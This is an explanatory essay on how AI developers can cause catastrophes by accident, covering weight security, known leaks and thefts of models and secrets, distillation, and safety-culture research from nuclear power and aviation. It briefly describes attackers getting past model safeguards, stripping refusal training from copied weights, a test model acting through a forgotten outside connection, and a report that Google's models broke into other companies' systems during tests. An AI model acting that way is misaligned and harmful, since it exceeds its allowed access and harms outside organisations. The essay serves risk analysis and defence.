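# Catastrophic accidents at AI developers: safety culture and the protection of model weights

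## What model weights are, and how a developer can cause a catastrophe by accident

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the best that existed when it was made. The companies that train such models, called developers here, can cause severe harm by accident. An employee may publish a model by mistake, an intruder may copy a poorly guarded one, or a training run or test may go wrong and affect people outside the company. Much of the risk depends on the company's ordinary habits, such as who can copy what, whether anyone checks, and what happens to an engineer who reports that something looks wrong. Other hazardous industries have studied these habits, which they call safety culture, since the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986.

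### Weights, their size and the worth of a copy

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. The developer starts with random weights, runs enormous quantities of text through the program, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that the next predictions are a little better. This work takes months and produces a file containing the weights. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights what the model will be able to do.

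Engineers also call these numbers parameters, and the size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters fills two terabytes at two bytes each, or one terabyte at one byte each, which is less precise but often adequate. Developers seldom publish parameter counts, so the trillion is illustrative, but the order of magnitude is about right. In a study of how to secure weights, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited an estimate that put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in the terabytes. That much data is hard to send across a network unnoticed, and RAND counted the size as an advantage for the defender, but it still fits on a portable hard drive.

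A developer can keep a model's weights closed, holding on to the file and selling access to the model over the internet, or make them open by publishing the file for anyone to download. Whether a particular model should be closed is a separate question. RAND observed that once a model's weights are public, guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

Developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A copy of a closed model's weights keeps only the safeguard added in training, which is the model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Anyone who holds the weights can weaken that tendency with some further training. The filters on questions and answers, the logs and the staff who suspend accounts all stay with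 the developer. In tests cited by the report, sophisticated attackers got past even the safeguards of 2025 about half the time when they had ten attempts. Someone with a copy of the weights has unlimited attempts and no account to lose. A developer can stop an outsider from using the model through a stolen password by cancelling the password, but it has no such control over stolen weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the developer's spending on data, computing and failed experiments, and pays only to run the model. RAND compared reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (A token is a piece of a word; four of them make about three English words.) At that price, a million words of output cost less than seven dollars. RAND's own conversion, $0.0065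 "per word", only makes sense per thousand words. These figures describe models of 2023, and both costs have changed since, but a thief still pays only the running cost. The thief does need hardware with enough memory to hold the model, which at this size means a server full of specialised chips. He also needs the architecture, the arrangement into which the numbers fit, though RAND thought that an attacker might infer it from the weights.

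### Three routes from an error to large-scale harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophe as harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, though in ordinary speech the word also covers much smaller disasters. No accident at an AI developer has come near the paper's threshold. The sequences of events described below are therefore partly conjecture, because only some of the early steps, and none of the final ones, are on record.

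An **accidental release** can start with something as small as the wrong permissions on a storage folder, the wrong file in an upload, or a researcher with legitimate access giving a copy to a friend. Strangers download the weights and share them. Some train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then share that version too. Eventually a copy reaches someone who wants to attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and the model helps him get further than he would have alone. The model has to be capable enough to provide that help, so the same mistake could be an embarrassment with one model and a disaster with its successor.

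As long as nobody outside has copied the weights, the developer can undo the mistake by closing the folder and checking the access log. After the first outside download, the developer has to rely on the person who downloaded the file to delete it, and once the file has begun to circulate, the mistake can't be undone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point out that an AI system can be duplicated by copy-and-paste, so recalling it is nearly impossible once it is public. In 2024 RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. The cases it cited included Meta's LLaMA of 2023.

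A developer can also publish weights deliberately and be wrong about what the model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Researchers later found a flaw in it that let human amateurs beat it consistently. If a well-studied game program can have an unknown weakness, a general model can presumably have an unknown dangerous ability, and a developer that discovers it after publishing the weights cannot withdraw them.

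**Theft.** A theft is an accident from the developer's point of view, since nobody there intended the weights to leave. An ordinary lapse may well have made it possible, such as an account that nobody closed or an alert that nobody read. The thief copies the file and runs it on his own machines, perhaps for years. Unlike a stranger who finds a leaked model, he has every reason to keep quiet, so fewer people get hold of the weights, but the developer may never learn that they were stolen. A state with large computing resources could run a great many copies at once. RAND insisted on including high-priority state operations among the threats, although discussions of commercial security often leave them out.

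A theft of model weights becomes irreversible once a machine the thief controls has received enough of the file to run the model. Until then, the developer can cut the connection, and a fraction of the weights is probably of little use. Afterwards, the developer can warn others and prepare for misuse, but it cannot retrieve the copy.

**A failure in training or testing.** This kind of accident can happen without any outsider's involvement. A programming error can train a model to do the opposite of what was intended, as happened when researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of a reward. A test can go wrong because the model is more capable than its testers assumed. Hendrycks and colleagues single out "gain-of-function" research, a term borrowed from virology, in which researchers deliberately train a model to be harmful to learn its limits and may create something considerably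 worse than they expected. To cause large-scale harm, the faulty or dangerous model must then affect the world outside the company. The company may deploy it without noticing the fault. Or the test environment may have a connection to outside systems that somebody forgot about or thought harmless, and the model, which can run commands, may act through it.

While the model's actions stay inside systems that the developer controls, staff can stop the run and delete the result. They lose that option once the actions affect outside systems, such as another organisation's computers, or once the weights have been copied out, at which point this route joins the other two. Software keeps running overnight, so staff may have little time to act.

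On each route, the last chance to prevent the harm comes inside the company, often before anyone there knows about the danger. Responding after the fact can do only a little, so safety depends mostly on what people do on ordinary days.

### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" first appeared officially in 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in its summary of the meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. *Reflections on Safeguards Culture* (2022), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), attributes the accident to both the operators' mistakes and the reactor's design. Better discipline in the control room would thus have addressed only part of the problem, and INSAG came to apply the idea to designers, managers and regulators as well as operators.

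INSAG left the meaning of "safety culture" open until the IAEA published *Safety Culture* in 1991. *Safety Culture* defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that the safety of a nuclear plant comes before everything else and that each safety issue gets "the attention warranted by [its] significance". Put more simply, it is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats hazards when safety competes with speed or cost. INSAG divided it into the framework that management provides and the way staff respond to that framework, and held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically.

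A workplace can have safety rules without having a safety culture. Suppose the sign on a fire door reads "keep shut", but somebody props the door open with a box every morning for deliveries, and the manager steps around the box on her way in. Nobody mentions it, because the last person who did got a shrug. The building has a rule, a sign and probably a signed training record for every employee, but in a fire the smoke will still come through the open door. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Safety culture* describes the same mechanism, in which people know that others are ignoring a procedure but overlook it, because it is "custom and practice" or because a complaint would be unwelcome and change nothing. At an AI developer, the ignored rule might be that two people must approve any copy of the weights, when the second approves every request from his phone without opening it.

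The concept's obvious weakness is its vagueness. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, notes that there is still no universal definition and lists several, from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". INSAG foresaw that every organisation would recognise itself in the description and answer "But this is what we do already", so it looked for visible signs of the underlying attitudes. The IAEA text of 1991 proposes questions for a plant's staff, such as whether they follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available. Asking staff this would reveal the problem with the fire door, which an audit of the written rules would miss.

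### Security culture, and where it conflicts with safety

Safety in this sense deals with errors, breakdowns and natural events, while security deals with people who intend harm and will look for a way around any protection. Security culture applies the idea of safety culture to deliberate attacks and the protection of secrets. It came later, when governments had begun to give nuclear security the same priority as safety. In the definitions now on the IAEA's website, safety must be "an overriding priority", while a security culture need only "support and enhance" security.

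Much of the work serves both safety and security. The IAEA's 2010 report on safety and security at nuclear plants gives the example of access controls, which keep unqualified workers away from vital equipment and keep intruders out. Robustness against human error also gives some protection against a malicious insider. Similarly, if fewer people can copy a model's weights, fewer can leak them by mistake and a thief has fewer accounts to steal. *Organizational Risks*, a chapter by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, recommends a "security mindset" for preventing accidents too. Staff would ask how someone might make a system fail on purpose, and would take apparently harmless errors seriously.

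But safety and security can conflict. A barrier that delays an attacker also delays the fire brigade. For AI developers, the most important conflict is over information. Safety improves when plants tell one another what went wrong, so that others can avoid the same accident, but security staff normally limit knowledge of weaknesses to a small group because an adversary could use it. Suppose a developer finds that its test environment had an open connection to the internet. Its safety staff will have good reason to want to tell the whole company, and arguably its competitors, who may have built theirs the same way. Its security staff will also have good reason to want the problem kept secret, at least until someone has fixed it.

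The nuclear bodies leave managers considerable discretion. Managers are to share safety information by default, withhold details that an attacker could exploit, and keep safety and security specialists talking to each other. A later review by the IAEA's advisory groups, from 2023, adds that the security field shares too little, which makes security less effective because people do not understand the threat they are meant to meet. The review suggests that separate safety and security cultures were useful at first, and that operators should now move towards a joint one. For an AI developer, this means that the need to protect weights does not by itself justify keeping mistakes secret.

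### Organisational failure as a source of catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that catastrophes can happen without malicious actors or competitive pressure. The space race had largely subsided by January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch. Chernobyl was a state project without international competitors, and an inadequately prepared night crew mishandled a safety test there. At a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, a procedural failure and poor maintenance let anthrax spores escape, and at least 66 people died. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in complex systems because no one can foresee all the ways in which the parts interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a maintenance tag covered the indicator lights that would have shown operators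 that a valve was closed.

They conclude that AI accidents will happen, because engineers understand deep learning far less well than nuclear reactors and the AI industry's standards are laxer. Developers must therefore keep accidents from growing into catastrophes. The record of aircraft carriers and air traffic control suggests that their success will depend largely on the organisation.

The historical cases are weaker evidence about competition than they appear. *Organizational Risks* blames Challenger on a culture of keeping up the pace of launches, which creates pressure similar to that of competition even if no rival was close. Sverdlovsk was a military facility in the middle of the Cold War. The cases support the narrower claim that an organisation can rush and overlook dangers for internal reasons, so removing its competitors would not reliably prevent either problem.

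Grey and Segerie instead treat accidents as a "risk amplifier", something that makes misuse and other dangers worse, rather than as a separate category. This seems the better description of theft, because the thief acts deliberately and the company's carelessness only lets him in. It fits badly when a training run or test goes wrong and harms people outside the company without anyone intending it. The company's own failure is then the cause, and preventing every theft would not remove it.

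## Which models and secrets have leaked or been stolen so far

Outsiders have obtained the weights of at least three models without the developer's consent, though none was a leading closed model. Most other known losses involved things less valuable than weights, such as a few weeks' use of a restricted model, unpublished drafts, source code and chip designs.

### Weights

NovelAI, a small American company that sells a story-writing program and an image generator, had the image generator's weights stolen in October 2022. The company announced soon afterwards that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. By then the weights and source code were circulating as a torrent, which users download from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. NovelAI had made the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, so the thief gained little beyond a better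 image generator.

Meta's LLaMA language models leaked without a break-in. On 24 February 2023, the company began offering them to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. Meta sent takedown requests, but too late to stop the models from spreading.

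The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, takes up only about 130 gigabytes, so its size gave little protection. One user ran it on a single specialised chip, and the computer scientist Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop. Meta gave complete copies to the researchers it approved, so keeping the weights secret depended on every one of them. *Runaway LLaMA* presented the leak as little cause for alarm and argued that openness does more good than harm. Meta seems to have reached a similar view, because it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

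The third leak came from a customer of Mistral, a French developer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted an unexplained language model on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2. Mistral had better models by then, so Mensch could make light of the leak, and he suggested that the poster might credit the company.

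### Use of a restricted model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a dozen launch partners, including itself, and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group of outsiders had begun using the model the day it was announced. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased models.

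The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern that Anthropic used for its other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) that hackers had taken this pattern from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. One member of the group also worked for an Anthropic contractor, and his access helped. The group therefore did not need to attack Anthropic's own systems.

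Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's environment, which suggests that it first heard about the access from journalists. It had found no sign that the group had got beyond that environment. The group did not take the weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route, although the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published. The group could keep anything the model had written for it in those two weeks. It described itself as curious and said that it had not used the model for attacks, but no outsider has confirmed this.

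### Documents and source code

Anthropic had already published internal material by mistake twice in the last week of March 2026. The first time, the system that stores content for its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026). Anyone who knew how to request them from the server could get nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Mythos and details of a private retreat for chief executives. Fortune had a Cambridge security researcher examine the files and told Anthropic on 26 March, and Anthropic then closed public access. Nobody has said publicly how long the files had been exposed. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" (CMS stands for content management system) and said that the drafts had nothing to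 do with its AI systems or customer data.

Five days later Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the complete source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic had released a new version of the program with a debugging file that pointed to the original code, about 512,000 lines. Within hours, strangers had copied all of it to public sites, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*. Anthropic withdrew the release, but too late to make much difference. Some programmers thought the reaction was exaggerated, because anyone determined enough could already have read a scrambled version of the code inside the program. The leak did not include any model weights.

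Anthropic again attributed the leak to human error, "not a security breach". It was reportedly the third mistake of its kind. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar exposure in February 2025. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX thought that somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this, which isn't very reassuring, because if staff followed every check and the code still went out, none of the checks covered an error the company had made before. In both of the March incidents, one person forgetting one setting could cause a leak, because publication was the default. The website store made files public unless someone changed the setting, and the software that builds Claude Code produces the debugging file unless someone switches it off.

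### Trade secrets and internal messages

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, was allowed to see much of what he took. In the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), a grand jury alleged that he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He spent five months of that time in China, where he helped raise money for a start-up that had offered to make him chief technology officer. Google logged its employees' file transfers and used software and analysts to look for suspicious ones. Ding converted the material to another format before uploading it, which helped him avoid detection.

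Google caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google apparently investigated no further for three weeks, until it learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as the head of another company. It then searched his earlier activity and found the other uploads, the oldest from nineteen months before. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. Google already had the necessary logs on the day of the interview and could have found the earlier uploads then.

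A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the trial evidence covered more than two thousand pages describing Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The department's account of the stolen secrets does not mention model weights.

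In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, while taking the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The government is appealing against the espionage ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four others. One of the four, the start-up investor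 MiraclePlus, denies ever investing in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

In 2023, an intruder also stole secrets from OpenAI by getting into an internal forum where staff discussed their work. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board that year, lists this in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) as a theft of "algorithmic secrets", meaning the methods and know-how that go into designing and training a model. She points out that such a secret may fit in a single sentence, so limiting the volume of outgoing data would not stop its theft, though it might stop the theft of terabytes of weights. The public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023 but made no announcement because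 the intruder had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual.

### A tester with access to unreleased models

Developers give outside organisations access to models for testing before release, so these testers are also worth attacking. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do, has published an unusually frank account of two incidents of its own (METR, 2026).

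In March 2026 a METR researcher put an application on a personal rented server, behind a login page. An AI had written much of the application, and a fault in the code silently disabled the login. An attacker found the open page, took the key to METR's account for publicly available models, and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's staff were used to very high usage and meaningless error messages, and their dashboard did not show everyone the warnings about excess requests. The models' developer had donated the credits, so no bill alerted METR to the usage, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. Once staff realised that no test explained the usage, they traced it to the server, cancelled the researcher's access and told the developer. The researcher had never had access to unreleased models, so the stolen key gave access only to models that any paying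 customer could use.

In May someone warned METR that attackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The attackers were trying stolen passwords, sending deceptive messages to staff and examining each new service METR put online. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying a database of test results. A flaw in the tool gave access to unpublished results, some of which concerned non-public models and should not have been in that database. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the tool in passing but, according to METR's evidence, had missed the flaw. METR treated both incidents as near misses and has since hired a head of security, set spending alerts and separated its public services from its internal ones.

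### The cases side by side

| Case | What got out | Entry point | Who noticed, and how soon | What the organisation said | Could it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Weights and code of an image generator | Break-in to code repositories | Public torrent, within days | Confirmed a breach | No |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | Probably someone with approved access | 4chan post, a week after release | Sent takedown requests | No |
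| Mistral, January 2024 | Weights of an old model, compressed | Employee of a customer | Users of Hugging Face, within days | Chief executive confirmed the leak | No |
| Anthropic's files, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Web store that was public by default | Fortune; period of exposure unknown | Human error | Store closed, after outsiders had read the files |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | About 512,000 lines of source code | Debugging file in a public release | Outside researcher; copies spread within hours | Human error, no security breach | No |
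| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | A vendor's environment | Bloomberg, after two weeks | Investigating; no wider impact found | Access yes, past answers no |
| Google (Ding), 2022–2023 | Chip and data-centre secrets | Employee with legitimate access | Google, 19 months after the first upload | Grateful for the verdict | Doubtful; the FBI searched his accounts in January 2024 |
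| OpenAI, 2023 | Internal discussion of research | Intrusion into a staff forum | OpenAI by April 2023; the public in July 2024 | No announcement at the time | No |
| METR, March 2026 | Key to public models, about $600,000 of credits | Researcher's personal server | METR, after about three weeks | Near miss, no sensitive data | Key cancelled, credits gone |
| METR, May 2026 | Nothing, as far as METR can tell | Exposed database tool | An informant and an independent researcher | Near miss | Nothing to reverse |

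In most of these cases, journalists, hobbyists or independent researchers learned of the leak or theft at least as early as the organisation did. Google and METR each caught a loss through their own checks, but Google took nineteen months and METR took three weeks. The three leaks of weights became known only because somebody posted the weights publicly.

### Distillation

American officials and developers have spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of a different kind of theft, through distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. With language models, this usually involves asking the stronger model a great many questions and training the weaker one on the answers. Developers constantly do this with their own models, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's models in violation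 of its terms of service.

A company that distils a model never obtains the weights. Toner told the Senate that nobody can steal a whole model this way, and that distillation only lets a developer shorten or skip some of the work on its own model. The company still needs researchers and chips for training, whereas a thief with the weights has a finished model. Its questions also pass through the victim's servers, where staff can count them and close the accounts. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, through more than 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages nearly 700 exchanges per account, which is not obviously different from what a keen customer might produce, so the pattern across accounts presumably mattered more than the activity on any one account.

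The dispute over distillation intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model not far behind the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, said the government had evidence of distillation from American models, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions, as Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*, both men described the practice as stealing, and nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. In September, American developers gave the authorities further warnings. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, described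 a method that is harder to block, in which a company buys records of other people's conversations with the model.

China's government denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly, and in July it threatened to answer any penalties with its own. In October, commenting on the sanctions over Ding, its commerce ministry attributed the country's progress to long-term research and open cooperation, and said this had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets. The reported replies come from the government, not from the accused companies.

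How much distillation has contributed to China's progress in AI is still in dispute. Toner, who relied on public information, thought in April that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees had classified briefings, so they may know more than Toner did, but they were also arguing for penalties. Neither position implies that anyone has taken weights.

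### Whether anyone has stolen a leading closed model

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their model weights, and a description of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click, and that a theft by a hostile group could endanger everyone. Alper reported on the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* and wrote that only a few thefts of weights are known. None of the companies commented immediately, and no answer appears to have become public by late November.

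People often make the stronger claim that no theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. This is true of the cases above, but it depends heavily on the words "leading" and "closed". An intruder stole NovelAI's weights, but they were for a specialised image generator. LLaMA was among the most capable models of its day, but Meta was already handing out copies. Mistral's model was closed but out of date.

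The claim is also much better evidence against some events than against others. If someone had stolen a leading model and published it, thousands of people would be running it within days, so it is safe to conclude that this has not happened. A government that stole one for its own use would tell nobody. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer puts the chance of such a theft so far at 20 per cent, and the chance that the public would have heard of it at 30 per cent. After hearing of none, the observer should revise the first figure to

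0.20 × 0.70 / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.15.

The silence has lowered the estimate from 20 to 15 per cent, which is not much comfort.

One explanation for the silence is that the developers defend their weights well, and the known facts are compatible with this. Anthropic's mistakes in March affected its website and the packaging of a program, and the weights may sit behind far stricter controls. But the size of the weights file is less of an obstacle to theft than it looks, since the hackers who broke into Mercor in spring 2026 took four terabytes of data. RAND also found in 2024 that developers could immediately improve their security in many ways. Serious attempts that failed would be evidence of good defence, and Khanna asked for such evidence. Without it, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the weights are well defended or nobody has yet tried to steal them.

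Perhaps few have tried to steal weights, because rivals have less need to when they can distil a closed model, hire researchers who know the methods, or download an open model. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 matches some leading closed models in some categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But Moonshot also concedes that Kimi K3 trails the best ones, and an intelligence service may want the abilities that a developer has held back from the market. China's shortage of chips also strengthens the motive for theft, because a company with stolen weights would not have to train the model itself. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000, Transformer reported.

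A developer might also have discovered a theft and kept quiet. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the 2023 intrusion for more than a year. Google knew in July 2026 that its models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, but disclosed it only when the Wall Street Journal asked, as Willison (2026) noted. When dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic in August about recent security lapses, both companies answered only in part, according to Representative Casar (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Stolen weights would be harder to hide than any of this, because many employees would know and the company would probably need the government's help, though the government might prefer secrecy too. None of the five findings in the House committees' report concerns stolen weights, but their subject was Chinese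 open models, and the report has a classified annex.

The remaining possibility is a theft that the developer has not noticed. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could reach Mythos, China must have done so already. This is a guess, and it concerns use of the model, which is easier to obtain than its weights. The delays at Google and METR are better evidence that a theft can go unnoticed. Google had a large security staff and complete logs, yet for nineteen months it missed an employee uploading files to an account on its own cloud service. Copying several terabytes should be easier to notice than copying a few hundred documents, if someone has decided how much outgoing data is normal and investigates anything above that. METR had not done this for its credits, and the loss of $600,000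 worth looked like ordinary use.

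## How safety culture changes the risk of an accident

METR's staff overlooked the theft of their credits because heavy usage and strange error messages had come to seem normal. Sociologists and psychologists have studied such lapses for decades, mostly in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and the armed forces. They disagree about how much a well-run organisation can do to prevent them. Charles Perrow thought some systems would have accidents however well people ran them. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organisations that ran such systems and rarely had accidents. James Reason described how an error gets past several layers of protection, and Diane Vaughan described how competent people come to accept a danger they can see.

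### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow classified hazardous systems by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see, often because those parts share a pipe, a power supply or a room. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little chance to stop or try something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, which Perrow thought was the worst combination because several small failures can interact and spread before anyone understands what is happening.

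Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the system contained too much water, so they cut back the pumps that were refilling it, and part of the core melted. None of the original faults was remarkable. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He doubted that more safety devices would help much, since every device adds parts that can interact with the others.

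Perrow also thought that managers of these systems faced a dilemma, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, whereas tight coupling requires everyone to follow central instructions immediately. He did not believe an organisation could do both, and he wanted governments to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

La Porte, Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley spent much of the 1980s studying organisations that seemed to avoid serious accidents despite dangerous work, including air traffic control centres and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, a very young crew lands jets on a short moving runway, surrounded by fuel and explosives, and much of the crew changes every year. Orders come from the top in quiet periods, but when something goes wrong, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.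 Weick and others often retold the story of a seaman on the USS Carl Vinson who lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in, and reported it. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

Researchers use the term "high-reliability organizations" for groups, such as aircraft carrier crews, that do dangerous work with few accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists some of their common practices. They value maintenance as well as new inventions, and they investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find someone to punish. They also have people with overlapping duties check one another's work, and watch for the confusion this overlap can cause. *Organizational Risks* recommends the same habits to AI developers but warns that they will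 not be enough. One reason for caution is that developers have much less chance to practise. Carrier crews repeat the same operation thousands of times, while a developer trains a new frontier model perhaps a few times a year, and each one is different from the last.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's account with La Porte and Roberts's. No accident had caused a nuclear explosion and no false alarm had started a war, which seemed to favour La Porte and Roberts, so Sagan searched the archives for near misses. If La Porte and Roberts were right, backup systems should have caught errors and the armed forces should have learned from them, whereas if Perrow was right, the backups should have caused some of the trouble.

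Sagan found many incidents of the kind Perrow would expect. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots who believed war had begun ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them. In 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force had kept bombers circling there so that, if the radar went silent, their crews could report whether it had been attacked. If the bomber had hit the radar, both would have gone silent, and commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

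Sagan also found that officers had often hidden such events, blamed them on someone junior or presented them as proof that the safeguards worked. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte replied that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley group, which had described how certain organisations worked and had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents.

Much of their disagreement depends on how one counts a near miss. At Volk Field an alarm system failed, as Perrow would predict, and then an officer used his own initiative, as La Porte and Roberts would predict. But the dishonest reporting is hard to reconcile with an organisation that learns from its mistakes, and Sagan's evidence on this point is strong. A developer can draw on both accounts by making its systems simpler and slower, for example by keeping fewer copies of a model's weights, so that it relies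 less on staff doing the right thing in the few minutes they may have.

### Why layers of protection fail together

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a protection, such as an alarm or a second signature, and each has holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes open briefly when somebody makes a slip. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, come from decisions that designers or managers made long before. In Anthropic's source code leak, the slip was a forgotten setting and the latent condition was the software's default.

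Layers are attractive because their failure rates multiply. Suppose that a developer has three checks on files leaving the company and that each misses one dangerous file in ten. If the checks fail independently, only one dangerous file in a thousand gets through all three. Now suppose that on one day in twenty everyone is rushing to release a product, and each check misses half the dangerous files. On the other days the checks work slightly better than before, so each still misses one in ten overall. The share that gets through is

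0.05 × 0.5³ + 0.95 × 0.079³ ≈ 0.0067.

This is about one file in 150, nearly seven times as many as before, and an auditor who tested each check separately would notice no change. The numbers are invented, but they show how culture can affect risk without making any particular safeguard look worse, because haste or cynicism affects all the checks at once.

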